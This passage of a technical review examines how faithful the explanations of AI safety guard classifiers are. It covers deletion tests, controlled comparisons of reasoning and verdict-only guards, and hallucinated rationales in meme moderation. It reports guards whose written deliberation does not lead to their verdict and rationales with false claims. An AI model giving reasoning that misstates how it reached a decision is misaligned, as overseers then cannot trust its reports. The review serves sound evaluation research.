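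More plausible highlights can also have less effect on the model than less plausible ones. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for highlighted evidence, compared LIME with attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different words. On film reviews, attention weights agreed better with human highlights, but removing the words LIME chose lowered the model's confidence more. This test favours LIME because LIME itself chooses words by removing them.

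### Measuring the effect of deletion

*ERASER* defines two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its original verdict when it reads the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and it should be high if the model relied on them. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and it should be close to zero if they were enough for the verdict.

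Suppose a guard flags "How do I hack my neighbour's email?" and highlights "hack" and "neighbour's", in that order of importance.

| Input | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.96 |
| Without "hack" | 0.60 |
| Without "hack" and "neighbour's" | 0.30 |
| Only "hack" and "neighbour's" | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66, and sufficiency is 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages comprehensiveness over several amounts of deletion. Here confidence falls by 0.36 after one word is deleted and by 0.66 after two, so the AOPC is 0.51. A guard whose confidence falls early gets a higher AOPC than one whose confidence falls later to the same level. DeYoung and colleagues adapted this measure from research on image classifiers and removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

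Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both favour long highlights. A guard that highlighted the entire prompt would have a perfect sufficiency of zero, and its comprehensiveness would be close to the maximum as long as it classified an empty prompt as safe. A fair comparison must therefore hold the number of deleted words constant.

### Results for LEG and ARBITER

Islam and Surdeanu took the words that LEG had marked as unsafe and ranked them by LEG's confidence in each mark. They then masked the top one, two or three words and recalculated the F1 of the verdicts each time. The results are for LEG large from a single training run.

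| Trained on | Tested on | Full prompt | One word masked | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 87.75 | 66.11 | 50.31 | 37.80 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 87.97 | 83.91 | 80.15 | 77.68 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 79.76 | 70.94 | 63.23 | 56.84 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 76.38 | 49.70 | 32.25 | 23.03 |

On Aegis 2.0, masking three words lowers LEG's in-domain F1 by 50 points, to 37.8. If precision is between 60% and 100%, that F1 corresponds to a recall of 23% to 28%, so LEG still flagged only about a quarter of the prompts labelled harmful. On WildGuardMix, F1 falls by only 10 points. Many of its prompts hide a request inside a longer scenario, so plenty of harmful wording probably remains after three words are masked.

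Islam and colleagues tested ARBITER only on harmful prompts it had correctly flagged. They deleted the first one, two or three phrases it had listed, or all of them, then reran ARBITER from the start, including its reasoning. Its average probability of "unsafe" was 0.99 before any deletion. The table shows how far this fell after they deleted all the phrases.

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
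|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.808 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.731 | 0.439 | 0.638 |
| ToxicChat | 0.778 | 0.575 | 0.572 |

The area over the curve ranges from 0.296 to 0.699 and averages 0.531. The effect is again smallest when ARBITER is trained and tested on WildGuardMix, where the average probability of "unsafe" is still 0.56 after every highlighted phrase is deleted. If most individual probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they often are for guards that reason first, ARBITER still flags more than half of these prompts. Either the remaining text is still harmful or the phrases leave out part of what ARBITER relied on.

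ARBITER's phrases agree best with the reference labels in this case, with an explanation score of 78.1. Across all nine combinations of training and test data, the correlation between the explanation score and the fall in probability is about −0.04. Nine results from three test sets are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that more plausible phrases have more influence on the verdict.

The two guards' results cannot show which has the more faithful highlights, because one study masked words and measured F1 on all prompts, while the other deleted phrases and measured probabilities on correctly flagged prompts. Changing only how words are removed can change which method ranks best. Ju and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words by importance on the same sentiment classifier. One came out best when they deleted words, another when they replaced words with likely alternatives, and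 the third when they substituted padding for the unimportant words.

### Why the verdict changes

Both studies conclude that the highlights are faithful. The results are some evidence for this, because they suggest that the verdicts don't depend entirely on something else, such as a prompt's length or the typical style of its source. But deleting the harmful words often makes the prompt harmless. Without its labelled words, the earlier example reads "Tell me how to into an account and", which a sound guard should not flag. A guard with accurate verdicts could therefore do well on this test by highlighting the words GPT-4o-mini would choose, even if it had no information about how it reached those verdicts.

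The LEG study calculates F1 using the labels of the original prompts. If masking makes a harmful prompt harmless and LEG correctly classifies it as safe, this counts as an error. Part of the drop in F1 from 87.75 to 37.8 may therefore come from correct classifications.

When a prompt is plainly harmful and the verdict is correct, it may not matter how a guard chose its highlights, as long as the verdict depends on them. But an explanation is most useful when the guard is wrong, and ARBITER's test leaves out all the false alarms. False alarms would make a better test because the prompt is harmless both before and after the deletion. If a guard flags a question about killing a Python process, highlights "kill" and passes the question without that word, the verdict cannot have changed because the deletion removed something harmful.

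XSTest provides plenty of such cases, since LEG large wrongly flags many of its safe prompts after training on Aegis 2.0. Islam and Surdeanu did not evaluate the highlights on XSTest because it has no word labels, but a deletion test does not need them.

Deletion also produces text unlike the training data. A guard may pass a broken sentence because it makes no sense, whichever words are missing. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the scores can depend on how a model handles such text. They added a detector that recognised when highlighted words were missing and set the model's confidence in its verdict to zero. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights on ordinary reviews stayed the same. With the detector, even random highlights scored 0.65.

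LEG and ARBITER have no such detector, but they could have learned to treat garbled text as safe. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes changing the input in ways that keep it natural. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) masks tokens only partly, which should also keep the input closer to normal text.

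Natural replacements could also help testers tell whether a guard's score falls because the harm has been removed or because particular words have. In the hacking example, a tester could replace "hack" with "break" and "steal" with "take without permission". The request would be just as harmful, so a guard that responded to its meaning should still flag it. If the score fell sharply, the guard must have depended on the exact words.

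### Missing controls

Neither study deleted random words for comparison, a control that DeYoung and colleagues included in *ERASER*. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, used this control when they trained a sentiment classifier on Yelp reviews and tested it on film reviews. Comprehensiveness for one highlighting method rose from 0.16 in-domain to 0.23 out-of-domain, but the score for random words also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19, so the method's lead over chance stayed at 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging highlights by how far they exceed the random score.

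The same pattern could affect ARBITER. When it is trained on WildGuardMix, its comprehensiveness is 0.439 in-domain but 0.731 on Aegis 2.0. Without random deletions as a control, it is impossible to tell whether the phrases are more faithful on Aegis 2.0 or whether deleting any text changes verdicts more easily there.

Masking random words is a weak control, however, because many would be words like "how" and "the". A stronger control would mask equally plausible words highlighted by a model with no access to the guard's verdict. Islam and Surdeanu already had such a model, the encoder trained only to label words. If masking its top three words lowered LEG's F1 as much as masking LEG's own top three, LEG's highlights would contain no special information about LEG. Neither study tried this control.

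Neither study measured sufficiency either. Measuring it would be especially useful for WildGuardMix, where many prompts probably contain more harmful wording than the guard highlights, so the highlighted words might be enough for the verdict even though deleting them does not change it. High sufficiency can also reveal a weakness in the guard. If "kill" alone is enough for the guard to flag a text, the highlight may be faithful, but the guard is relying on a keyword. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe the complementary check of erasing the least relevant words and seeing whether the decision stays the same.

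In another design, one part of the system selects words and a second part classifies the prompt from those words alone, so the rest of the prompt cannot directly affect the verdict. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests, classifiers of this kind did about as well on new datasets as those that read the full text. But the selection may still mislead. Hsia and colleagues point out that the first part could decide the verdict itself and encode it in the selection, for example by selecting a full stop for one label and a comma for the other.

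### Highlights on other datasets

The explanation labels also show how well plausible highlighting carries over to new data. The table gives explanation scores averaged over three training runs.

| Guard | Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG large | Aegis 2.0 | 79.60 | 66.66 | 63.18 |
| | WildGuardMix | 76.93 | 75.83 | 61.56 |
| | ToxicChat | 52.77 | 38.07 | 65.99 |
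| ARBITER | Aegis 2.0 | 76.39 | 72.38 | 67.59 |
| | WildGuardMix | 76.22 | 78.12 | 68.17 |
| | ToxicChat | 65.00 | 62.71 | 66.71 |

LEG's highlights transfer poorly from ToxicChat to other datasets. Highlights from the version trained on ToxicChat score 27 points lower than the in-domain version's on Aegis 2.0 and 38 points lower on WildGuardMix. Its verdicts lose far less, about 10 and 20 points respectively. Even if such a guard's verdicts hold up reasonably well on new data, an operator cannot assume that its highlights will too.

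Training on verdicts and highlights together may contribute to this. The encoder that learns only to label words scores 47.9 when trained on ToxicChat and tested on WildGuardMix, 10 points higher than LEG large, although it scores 20 points lower than LEG large on ToxicChat itself. This result is an exception to Islam and Surdeanu's claim that LEG consistently outperforms this baseline on new datasets. LEG's score also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

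The explanation score falls less when the topic is new but the dataset is familiar. When Islam and Surdeanu removed topics from WildGuardMix's training data, the explanation score on copyright fell by 7 points, far less than the F1 of the verdicts. On the other three topics, it fell by less than 3 points or not at all.

ARBITER's highlights transfer better than LEG large's in five of the six out-of-domain tests, with the widest margins after training on ToxicChat. Most of that advantage seems to come from ARBITER's larger language model. After training on ToxicChat, the same model without any reasoning scores 60.7 on both Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, well above LEG. ARBITER's reasoning and training method together add another 5 points on Aegis 2.0 and 3 on WildGuardMix.

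A guard can score about as well on these tests without writing out its reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) replaces ARBITER's written arguments with 32 learned tokens that the model processes all at once. The new guard's explanation scores are within 1.6 points of ARBITER's in all nine combinations.

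These scores measure only plausibility, and a guard that learned a narrow policy might faithfully highlight words that the labels leave out. The ToxicChat version of LEG large has an explanation score of only 52.8 on Aegis 2.0, compared with 79.6 for the in-domain version. But masking its top three words lowers its verdict F1 by 53 points, slightly more than the 50 points for the in-domain version. If highlighted words affected the verdict only to the extent that they matched a reader's choices, masking them should have lowered F1 less for the ToxicChat version. However, its low score may come from labelled words that LEG failed to mark, while its top three were still the most harmful words in the prompt. Separate precision and recall figures for the marked words would help distinguish these explanations.

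## Experiments on whether written reasoning decides the verdict

Some guards write several sentences of reasoning along with the verdict. To test whether a guard relies on its reasoning, researchers have trained one model with and without reasoning, had a guard reason about the same prompt again, and compared the reasoning's conclusion with the label that follows it. Deleting phrases from the prompt, the test used for highlighted evidence, does not measure this.

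### Reasoning before and after the verdict

To build GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues first trained Llama models to write their reasoning and then a verdict, using 460,659 reasoning steps that GPT-4o had written to fit the correct labels. They then had the trained model answer each training item several times, with some randomness, and kept the items it got right only some of the time. For each of these, they picked one correct and one incorrect answer and trained the model to prefer the correct one, with extra weight on items it usually got wrong.

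An answer counted as correct if its verdict matched the label. This procedure does not reward the model for basing its verdict on its written reasoning, so a model could do well by reaching a verdict while reading the prompt and then writing reasoning to fit it.

A verdict-first guard such as YuFeng-XGuard writes its explanation after its verdict. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the explanation cannot have caused the verdict. *OmniGuard* (2025), which presents a guard for several kinds of media, lists the guard's outputs as a verdict, the violated categories and then a critique. It calls the critique an "explicit intermediate representation of the model's decision process", but the critique cannot be an intermediate step towards the verdict if the guard writes its outputs in that order.

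An explanation written after the verdict may still be accurate, because the model can draw on the same internal states that produced the verdict, which it computed when reading the prompt. Explanations can also affect verdicts through training. *ThinkGuard* (2025) fine-tunes a small guard on critiques in which a stronger model justifies safety classifications. Learning to write critiques changes the guard's weights, so it could change the verdicts even if the guard gives its verdict before its critique.

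Doubts about written reasoning go back to work on general language models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's reasoning can look plausible without reflecting the actual basis of its answer. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a later study in which three models built for reasoning gave substantially more faithful reasoning than ordinary models, although that study tested only one kind of misleading hint.

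*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) disturbed a model's reasoning about safety and tracked a safety-related internal signal. The disturbance changed the signal for many steps in hard cases, but the model soon returned to its original course in easy ones. If guards behave the same way, their reasoning may matter for a minority of difficult prompts, and an average over a whole test set could hide the effect.

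### The LeanGuard comparison

Na built the LeanGuard encoder as part of a study of whether guards need to reason. The main experiment used GuardReasoner's training data, which has a label and reasoning for every example. One copy of a model learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and another learned to write only the verdict. Both copies were trained for one pass over the same data with the same optimiser. The scores average the F1 for prompt harm, response harm and refusal over three training runs.

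| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not trained | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no measurable difference on Llama. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.4 points, so with three runs of each version the 95% interval for the difference could be as wide as ±0.9 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit under this training, but not a small one. T5 scored seven points lower with reasoning, but Na gives this result less weight because a small model of that type may build on its own mistakes as it writes.

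These results contradict GuardReasoner's ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributed. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning raised the average for the same 1B Llama model from 72.3 to 81.0. (Their table gives the lower figure as 74.71, but the three task scores beside it average 72.28.) Na's verdict-only version scored nine points higher than Liu's. Differences in scoring do not explain the gap, because Na's scorer gives the released GuardReasoner 1B a score of 82.05, close to the 81.75 in the GuardReasoner paper.

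Most of the gain that Liu and colleagues attributed to reasoning therefore seems to come from a weak comparison model. Their verdict-only models also had odd results: the 8B version scored 5 points lower than the 1B version, and its F1 on refusals was 56.6, compared with 87.7 for a version trained on WildGuardMix alone.

The released GuardReasoner 1B, which was trained with three passes through the data and then the preference stage, scores 0.6 points above Na's verdict-only Llama. Na didn't train a verdict-only Llama for equally long, so it is unclear whether the reasoning or the longer training produced this lead. Na's conclusion that reasoning doesn't help at 3 billion parameters is based on comparing GuardReasoner 3B (82.50) with the LeanGuard encoder, two models that differ in much more than reasoning.

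The paper also argues that reasoning guards are no more robust. LeanGuard, an encoder, lost only 0.81 points for every 10% of its training labels that Na deliberately corrupted. However, the only other model in that test was a verdict-only T5, so the result shows that LeanGuard tolerates bad labels but not how well a reasoning guard would.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8% and the reasoning guard 10.1%. The two guards also have different architectures, but the earlier experiments at strict thresholds found a similar loss when a single base model reasoned before its verdict. Reasoning therefore probably explains at least part of the low recall.

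### Reasoning about the same prompt again

To explain why reasoning did not improve accuracy, Na proposes that the guard decides first and then writes a justification. The guard generates the reasoning from the prompt, so it adds no information to what is in the prompt. Na accepts that the reasoning could still make the decision easier to compute, but offers two measurements as evidence that it does not.

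In the first experiment, the guard generated reasoning for each input several times, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. Na takes this as a sign that the verdict was fixed in advance, but reasoning that is consistently useful would give the same result. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper gets 408 every time, even though the written working produces the answer.

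Suppose that a guard's verdict before reasoning is wrong on 20 of 100 prompts, and that reasoning corrects the same 15 every time. Re-sampling the reasoning would never change the final verdict, even though reasoning decided it on those 15 prompts. Na shows formally that if reasoning leaves the initial verdict unchanged with a probability of at least 1 − ε, it can correct very few mistakes when ε is small. But re-sampling doesn't measure ε, because it compares two verdicts that both come after reasoning, not the verdicts before and after it.

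The second measurement used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the guard's internal state as input. Na fitted it to the state just before the verdict and then applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both early and late. The guard has already processed the whole input by the first word of its reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the probe finds signs of harm that early.

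The average can also stay steady while individual cases change. If reasoning moved ten inputs from "safe" to "unsafe" and ten others from "unsafe" to "safe", the average would hardly move. The share of inputs on which the early reading matched the final verdict would be more informative. The verdict can change during reasoning, at least in general chat models. In the example from the study of strict thresholds, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote.

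The loss of recall at strict thresholds also suggests that reasoning changes at least how confident the guard is. If the text only restated a verdict the guard had already reached, the guard would rank items in roughly the same order with or without it, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate would stay about the same.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, repeated the re-sampling test on a 3B reasoning guard for text and images. Two independent rounds of reasoning led to different verdicts on 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of image items. Reasoning length had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was right (−0.03), but this is weak evidence against a benefit from longer reasoning, because a guard may write more about harder items, which would hide any such benefit. Na describes these results as evidence about what reasoning adds, not as a controlled ablation.

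A more direct test compares a guard's verdicts with and without reasoning on the same items. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *AdaGuard* while training guards at the bank Capital One. Their guards check a text against several policies and determine for each policy whether to reason. Whenever a guard reasoned, the researchers also sampled a verdict from it without reasoning.

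| Guard built on | Wrong verdicts that reasoning corrected | Correct verdicts that reasoning spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 23% | about 17% |
| Nemotron Nano 4B | about 20% | about 18% |

The percentages are shares of all the verdicts on which the guard reasoned near the end of training. The verdicts with and without reasoning differed about 40% of the time, far more often than in Na's test. Some of these changes must be chance, since the guard samples each verdict separately and mostly reasons about cases it considers hard. But if reasoning had no effect, corrections and spoiled verdicts should be about equally common. They are nearly equal for Nemotron, but for Gemma the share of corrections is about six percentage points higher. Comparing two verdicts sampled without reasoning for each case would show how much of the 40% is chance.

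Reasoning helped mainly in difficult cases, which the researchers identified by how often three other models disagreed. Before the final stage of training, it raised the Gemma guard's F1 by 7 to 9 points on hard policies and made little difference on easy ones. Across all the test sets, the finished guard averaged a macro-F1 of 89.3 without reasoning, 89.7 when it always reasoned and 90.3 when it chose whether to reason.

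### Replacing the reasoning with different text

None of these experiments changes what the reasoning says and then checks the verdict. *LIFT* (2025), which trains general models to depend more on their written reasoning, gives a formula for such a test. If q is the question, r the reasoning and a the original answer, the effect of step i is

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾),

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning with step i altered. Suppose that a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 after its own reasoning. If an altered step lowers this to 0.60, the effect is 0.46. If the probability only falls to 0.94, the effect is 0.01, and the guard was hardly using that step.

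A tester could keep a guard model's prompt, replace its reasoning with a competent argument for the opposite verdict, and have the model generate only the label. If the label stayed the same, the verdict would depend on the prompt rather than the written reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call this direct route from prompt to answer a shortcut and distinguish it from the route through the written reasoning.

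A tester could also replace the guard's reasoning with irrelevant sentences of the same length. If the guard performed as well with these, the benefit would come from the extra computation and not from the content of the reasoning. A paraphrase of the original reasoning could serve as a control, since it should not change the verdict. The tester would also have to remove any closing sentence that states the verdict, such as "this request is therefore harmful", because a guard that merely copied it would seem to be following the argument.

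Even if a guard's verdict followed the replaced text every time, the guard might have reached an initial classification while reading the prompt and then generated its original reasoning to match. That reasoning would still cause the final verdict, but it might omit whatever led to the initial classification.

Overconfidence makes the effect of written reasoning harder to measure. In Na's later paper, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's verdict scores were practically zero or one, so altering a step might weaken the guard's support for a verdict without visibly changing the probability. Jia and colleagues found that measures that compare probabilities can fail when a model is nearly certain. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes, were more stable in such cases.

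Islam and colleagues ran a related test on LR-Guard, their successor to ARBITER, which replaces the written arguments with 32 learned tokens. They replaced the guard's internal states at those tokens with those from another prompt of similar length that it had classified correctly. The guard's confidence in the original prompt's correct label rose on average when the two prompts had the same label and generally fell when they had opposite labels.

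The same-label swaps are a useful control because they show that swapping alone does not disrupt the guard, so the verdict depends on what these internal states contain. However, the states may simply hold the answer, without any weighing of arguments. The test also does not examine written reasoning, since LR-Guard produces readable text only on request, after the verdict, and never takes that text as input.

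### Learning from reasoning without writing it

Reasoning could improve a guard during training, by giving it more to learn from, or during use, as the guard writes the reasoning out. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, a study from NVIDIA, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) provide evidence on both. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, using reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had been given the correct labels. For one version, they included reasoning in only half of the examples, and a marker at the start of each input indicated whether the model should write reasoning.

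The guards were tested on standard safety benchmarks and on two datasets with custom rules. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection. CoSA covers content in settings where the usual rules do not apply, such as slurs in games or graphic descriptions in legal work. The figures are average F1 scores.

| Training and use | Safety benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
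|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Trained on reasoning, writes it | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Trained on one-sentence reasoning, writes it | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Trained in both modes, writes reasoning | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Trained in both modes, writes only the verdict | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |

The last two rows are the same model with reasoning switched on and off. On the safety benchmarks, switching it off did not lower the score, and the model still beat the one trained on verdicts alone by 1.5 points, so any gain from reasoning there came from training. On CoSA, writing the reasoning added 3.3 points. Writing it out seems to help when the rules are unfamiliar or contradict those in the training data. Na predicts a benefit for a different kind of task, where applying a policy takes several steps or combines several rules.

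The CoSA results are also the least certain. When one trained model answered repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points on CoSA, compared with less than 0.5 on the safety benchmarks. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs. Almost all of the improvement on custom rules comes from CoSA, since the DynaGuardrail scores are within a point of each other. NVIDIA's finding that reasoning improves generalisation therefore depends mostly on one test set. The finding hardly conflicts with Na's result on ordinary benchmarks, because the 0.9-point gain from reasoning on those benchmarks is about the size that Na's experiment could have missed.

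Other guards have dropped the written reasoning with no loss of accuracy. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* presents CoLaGuard, which learns to write rationales, then gradually compresses them into internal steps. CoLaGuard builds on GuardReasoner's reasoning data. Its 8B version scores 89.4 on WildGuardMix and 75.3 on ToxicChat, compared with 89.0 and 74.8 for GuardReasoner 8B. LR-Guard averages 79.8 over nine combinations of training and test data, compared with 79.6 for ARBITER.

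NVIDIA's study also found that reasoning reduces the amount of training data needed. With reasoning, a random sample of 5,000 examples gave an average F1 of 84.0, slightly higher than the verdict-only model reached with all of WildGuardMix. The average was 74.6 with 500 examples, 78.0 with 1,000 and 82.8 with 2,500.

However, a verdict-only model may not need the whole dataset either. LeanGuard reached 81.4 with a quarter of its training data, 1.5 points below its score with all of it. To show that reasoning accounts for the saving, the researchers would need to compare the reasoning model with a verdict-only model trained on the same 5,000 examples. Each example with reasoning also includes about 300 extra tokens from a far stronger model, which give the guard much more to learn from. Extra passes through the data matter too, as a guard trained for 50 passes over the same 500 examples scored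 82.8.

### Reasoning and the training loss in ARBITER

ARBITER combines reasoning with a new training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The ordinary loss averages the model's errors over all output tokens, so a one-token label in a 100-token output gets 1% of the weight. Islam and colleagues instead average the errors separately within the reasoning, the label, the evidence phrases and the other parts of the output, then add the averages with chosen weights. The label gets about a third of the total weight, however long the reasoning is.

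The ablation trained five versions of the guard on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The table shows average F1 on prompts. In "simple" reasoning, the model reasons through the decision directly, and in "two-sided" reasoning, it argues for both verdicts before choosing one.

| Reasoning | Loss | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 84.4 | 75.3 |
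| Simple | Ordinary | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Two-sided | Ordinary | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Simple | New | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Two-sided (ARBITER) | New | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With the ordinary loss, adding reasoning lowered F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons. ARBITER, which combines reasoning with the new loss, scored about 1.5 points higher than the version with the ordinary loss and no reasoning. The ablation has no version with the new loss and no reasoning, so it does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of reasoning. The new loss might also help without reasoning, because that output still contains evidence phrases and formatting as well as the label. If it added about 1.5 points there, reasoning would have contributed nothing on average.

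The two kinds of reasoning can be compared more cleanly, because both have a version trained with the new loss. Arguing for both sides raised the out-of-domain score by 1.7 points and lowered the in-domain score by 0.4. These scores appear to come from single training runs, and ARBITER's results on some tests varied by about a point between runs.

The ablation also suggests a weakness in the LeanGuard comparison. Na seems to have used the ordinary loss, under which the verdict counts for little beside more than 200 tokens of reasoning. A loss that gave the verdict more weight might have raised the score of the version with reasoning, so Na's finding that reasoning brings no benefit may apply only to training with the ordinary loss.

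### When the reasoning does not lead to the label

ARBITER's output lets readers check whether the verdict follows from the text before it. After the two arguments, the guard writes a deliberation that should choose between them, then a one-word "winner", and finally the label with any evidence phrases. Islam and colleagues had two people read this reasoning for 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from the Aegis 2.0 test set.

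| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Deliberation and winner | about 85% |
| Deliberation and final label | about 85% |
| Winner and final label | 99.5% |
| Deliberation and correct label | about 80% |

The two readers agreed on at least 95.5% of the prompts, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the gap. In about 30 of the 200 cases, the guard wrote a deliberation and then named a winner that did not follow from it, so something other than the deliberation's conclusion must have decided those verdicts. The 99.5% agreement between winner and label shows only that the label repeats a choice the guard has just written down, not that the deliberation led to that choice.

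Some of these deliberations may have favoured the opposite verdict, and others may have ended before reaching one. ARBITER's deliberations are limited to 40 tokens, and the readers judged that in about 15% of cases at least one part of the reasoning did not do what it was meant to do. Only in the first case does the guard's verdict contradict its reasoning, since a deliberation that ends early has no conclusion to contradict. Separate counts of the two failures would show how often each happens.

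The deliberation is also less accurate than the verdict it is supposed to explain. It reached the correct label in about 80% of cases, while ARBITER's error rates on the full Aegis test set correspond to about 86% accuracy on a balanced sample.

The deliberation and the label agree for the other 170 prompts. This agreement could occur because the reasoning decides the verdict, or because the guard generates a justification to match a verdict already determined. A mismatch is more informative than a match, and an operator could send mismatched cases to a human reviewer. If a service showed users the deliberation as the reason their message was blocked, at this rate about one in seven of those users would read reasoning that does not lead to the verdict.

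## Checking what written explanations say against the content

Suppose a guard blocks a question about killing a Python process and explains that the user wants to kill a pet snake. Anyone who reads the question can see that the explanation is wrong, without altering the guard's input or looking inside the model. Researchers use three checks of this kind. They compare the explanation's factual claims with the content, check whether it gives the reason for harm that the dataset's annotators chose, or test whether a reader could work out the verdict from it.

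These checks compare the explanation with the content without examining the model, so they cannot show what caused a verdict. A rationale may describe the content correctly even though the guard relied on something else. A false rationale may also be faithful to how the guard reached its verdict. If the guard did interpret "Python" as a snake, its explanation would accurately describe a mistaken decision.

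### Checking claims one at a time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, applied the first two checks to memes. Their four datasets cover COVID-19, US politics, misogyny and the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. Most of the "guards" they tested were general Qwen models that can read images, prompted to say whether a meme was harmful. In the baseline, called simple reasoning here, the model describes the meme, reasons about it and gives a verdict. Eight other methods add to this, for example with a debate between two instances of the model or with tools for enlarging part of the image.

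The researchers check a rationale's claims in three steps:

1. A language model separates statements that describe the image from statements that interpret it.
2. The same model breaks each description into single facts.
3. A second model looks at the image and answers yes or no to each fact.

The visual evidence score is the share of facts that get a yes. Suppose a rationale contains the sentence "A man in a red hat is holding a bottle of medicine". This yields five facts: there is a man, he wears a hat, the hat is red, he holds a bottle, and the bottle contains medicine. If the bottle contains bleach instead, the score is 80%.

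With simple reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored between 73% and 81% on the four datasets, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of its claims failed the check. Mistakes about details, such as colours and who is doing what, were more common than mistakes about whether an object was there. In one example, a film character raises a fist, but the rationale describes a video-game character holding a gun.

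The checking model can be wrong too. One meme was too blurred for the researchers to read its captions, so they accepted the model's answer.

A false claim gives a reviewer reason to look again, even if nobody knows what caused the verdict, because the guard either misread the content or added something that isn't there. But if 20% of claims are false and errors are independent, a rationale with 15 claims has a 96% chance of containing at least one false claim. A reviewer who rechecked the content after every false claim would have to recheck nearly everything, so it makes more sense to concentrate on claims that the verdict depends on.

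### Naming the right reason for harm

A guard can describe a meme correctly and still misunderstand why it is harmful. Wang and colleagues count three such errors:

- In over-flagging, the guard flags a harmless meme and gives it a harmful meaning that the facts in its own rationale do not support.
- In under-flagging, it passes a harmful meme by explaining away harmful content that its rationale mentions.
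- In misattribution, it correctly flags a harmful meme but gives the wrong target, type of harm or stance.

The safety attribution score combines the three error rates:

score = 1 − (o + u + m) / 3,

where o is the over-flagging rate among false alarms, u the under-flagging rate among missed memes, and m the misattribution rate among correct flags. On the Pride dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had rates of 10.3%, 13.0% and 45.1%, which gives a score of 77.2%. The average hides the fact that nearly half of the correct flags came with the wrong attribution. Some of those may be unfair to the model, because the reference answer in this dataset is the meme's stance, while the judging prompt asks whom the meme targets. On the misogyny dataset, where the reference is the type of misogyny, the same model's misattribution rate was 16%.

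The judge is a language model that reads only the rationale and is told to assume the rationale describes the image accurately. It counts over-flagging only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful interpretation, so a false alarm with a debatable justification does not lower the score.

More accurate methods usually had worse attribution. These are some of the results for the 7B model on the Pride dataset:

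| Method | Accuracy | Visual evidence score | Safety attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reasoning | 60.2 | 75.7 | 72.7 |
| MIND (debate) | 64.7 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| ALARM (learns from clear cases) | 64.3 | 70.8 | 66.4 |
| DyFo (searches the image) | 63.1 | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| Thyme (trained to use image tools) | 74.6 | 77.5 | 65.3 |

Across all four datasets and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an elaborate method was more accurate than simple reasoning in 47 cases. The attribution score was lower than with simple reasoning in 44 of these cases, and the visual evidence score in 41. Some of the differences are tiny, and the comparisons share baselines, so they are not independent.

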